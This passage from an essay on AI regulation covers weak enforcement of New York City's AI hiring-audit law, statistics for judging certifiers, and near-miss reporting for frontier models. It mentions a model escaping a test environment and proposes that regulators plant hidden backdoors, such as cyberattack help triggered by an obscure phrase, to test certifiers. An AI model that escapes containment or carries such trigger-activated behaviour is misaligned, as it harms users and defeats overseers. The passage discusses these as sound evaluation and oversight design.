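Other employers probably broke the law. Wright and colleagues report that auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers had a motive to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year. The published results fit this explanation, since only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that. Larger fines would help, as would some legal protection for employers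 that publish a bad result and fix the tool.

At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. In such a case, a missing audit can mean that the law had an effect. Discrimination may not have fallen, though, because the people who replaced the tool may be more biased than it was, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias.

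The city could separate these explanations by choosing employers at random and requiring each to list its past and present hiring tools and show how recruiters use the scores. Wright and colleagues also propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, and collecting all the audits in one public repository.

### What the state auditors found

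The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

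DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors used. DCWP had hardly used its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received very few complaints, its hotline had lost most of the auditors' test calls, and its review covered only companies that had published something. None of this could reveal an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

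DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology experts, and ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited a lack of resources.

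The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, along with a larger budget, more staff and a division for data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws. The rules for hiring tools look unlikely to change before July 2027, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes to them.

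The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill from May would create an AI oversight office and a complaint portal inside DCWP, according to Hoodline (2026). A portal could solve the problem of lost calls, but applicants still can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it.

### Seven measures

New York had no list of covered employers, so it could not even calculate a compliance rate. A regime that keeps such a list from the start can track the following measures.

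| Measure | What a bad value looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants refused | Almost none for years | Applicants may have prepared well, or withdrawn when they expected to fail; lax certifiers produce the same figure |
| Certificates revoked | None, even after serious incidents | Some revocations only reflect unpaid fees or discontinued products |
| Differences between certifiers | Very different pass rates for similar products | Certifiers may attract different clients; if all are equally lax, there is no difference to see |
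| Surprise re-inspections | A second team often finds that a certified product fails | The product may have changed since the first assessment; both teams may miss the same fault |
| Fines imposed and collected | Many proven violations but few fines, or large fines that stay unpaid | A low total may mean that companies comply; a high one may come from a single case |
| Time from incident to action | Months, when people are still in danger | Averages often leave out cases that are still open; a quick warning letter may count as action |
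| Incidents among certified and uncertified systems | Certified systems cause as many incidents for the same amount of use | Careful companies may be the ones that apply; certified companies may report more of their incidents |

An agency that reports its median time to close cases should report serious cases separately and include those still open. Suppose it closes nine cases about late paperwork in ten days each, while a tenth, about a dangerous model, has been open for two years. The median for all ten cases is ten days, which doesn't show the delay in the serious one.

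Comparing certified with uncertified systems is harder. If 1% of certified hiring tools and 3% of uncertified ones cause an incident in a year, certification may have prevented some harm, or the more careful companies may have applied first. A government can separate these explanations if certification is compulsory and there are too few certifiers to assess everyone at once. It can draw lots to decide which companies go first, then compare them with those still waiting. It would need roughly 800 companies in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably, so the method could work for hiring tools but not for frontier developers, because there are too few of them.

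Most of these percentages mean little for frontier developers because there are so few of them. With six applicants, a single refusal moves the refusal rate from zero to 17%. An agency would learn more by having a second team repeat part of each assessment and explain any disagreement.

### Two certifiers

Suppose certifiers A and B each assess 500 hiring tools against the same standard. A passes 98% and B passes 80%. A may be lenient, B may be too strict, or A may have received better tools to assess.

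To find out, the regulator sends a second team, as in the Gujarat trial, to reassess a random 100 of the tools that each certifier passed. The team also reassesses 100 tools that B refused and all ten that A refused. It tests the stored version that the certifier saw, without knowing the original result. The table shows three possible results, assuming that A's ten refusals were all correct.

| | A has better applicants | A is lenient | B is too strict |
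|---|---|---|---|
| A's passes that should have failed | 3% | 18% | 3% |
| B's passes that should have failed | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| B's refusals that should have passed | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Faulty tools among all A's applicants | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty tools among all B's applicants | 21% | 21% | 6% |

The last two rows add together the tools that each certifier rightly refused and those it wrongly passed. When A is lenient, for example, it refuses 2% of its applicants and wrongly passes 18% of the other 98%, so about 20% of its applicants have faulty tools. The figure for B is almost the same, at 21%, so the difference in pass rates comes from the certifiers rather than from their applicants.

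If the team reassessed only the tools that passed, it could not tell whether certifier B had better applicants or was too strict, because the figures for passes would be the same either way. A certifier that wrongly refuses good products raises costs and drives applicants to lenient rivals, but regulators may be tempted to skip reassessing refusals because a refused product hurts no customers.

The sample also has to be large enough. If the team finds 18 faulty tools among 100 that A passed and 3 among 100 that B passed, the true rates probably lie between 12% and 27% for A and between 1% and 8% for B, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If it checks only 20 from each and finds 4 faulty tools from A and 1 from B, the difference could easily be chance.

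Re-inspection can't find a fault in the standard itself. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate. This can happen when an audit averages results across different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for engineering jobs, but 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. Overall it selects half of each sex, so its impact ratio is 1.00, but within each kind of job the ratio is 0.67. New York lets several employers rely on one audit of pooled records, which makes such errors easier to miss, and a second auditor who repeated the same calculation would miss them too.

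### Why catastrophes are a poor measure

The main purpose of rules for frontier models is to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare for us to judge the rules by whether one happens. If the chance of one is 1% a year without regulation, and a good regime halves it to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% with the regime and 90% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that the regime works.

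A regulator would need about 600 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.5%, by the same 3/*n* rule that limits what testing can prove. The models would have changed greatly long before then. A single catastrophe would not settle whether the regime works either, because a catastrophe is only twice as likely in a given year without the regime as with it.

Near misses are more frequent than incidents that cause harm. A developer might find that a thief has copied a model's parameters but not yet used them, or that a model has escaped from a test environment without hurting anyone. A regulator can use reports of such events to learn which safeguards failed and warn other developers, as in aviation.

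The number of reports is a much worse guide to safety than their contents. Suppose developers have 100 near misses in a year and report 20 of them. The government then protects companies that report, and safety also improves, so the next year developers have 60 near misses and report 30. Reports have risen by half even though near misses have fallen by 40%.

An independent source of evidence helps correct for incomplete reporting. If auditors read a sample of developers' records and find 20 near misses, 10 of which the developers had already reported, the reporting rate is about 50%. A total of 30 reports would then suggest about 60 near misses. This estimate will be too low if developers mainly report the incidents they expect auditors to find.

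Even an accurate count may not track the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that only 10 of the original 100 near misses could have led to mass deaths. If the improvement removed only near misses from the other 90, the total would fall to 60 but the risk of mass deaths would stay the same. Regulators therefore need to rank near misses by how many safeguards were left when the incident stopped. They will still know nothing about incidents that nobody noticed or reported, such as a terrorist getting useful advice from a model, and some catastrophes may come without any warning.

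Regulators can test certifiers with deliberately faulty models to learn something about the dangers they miss. An agency could train models with hidden faults, such as helping with cyberattacks when a prompt contains an obscure phrase, and give them to certifiers without revealing which models it has altered. A certifier that found only 6 of 20 faults would have a clear problem, however often it refuses to certify models. Finding all 20 would show only that the certifier can detect the kinds of fault the agency thought to plant.
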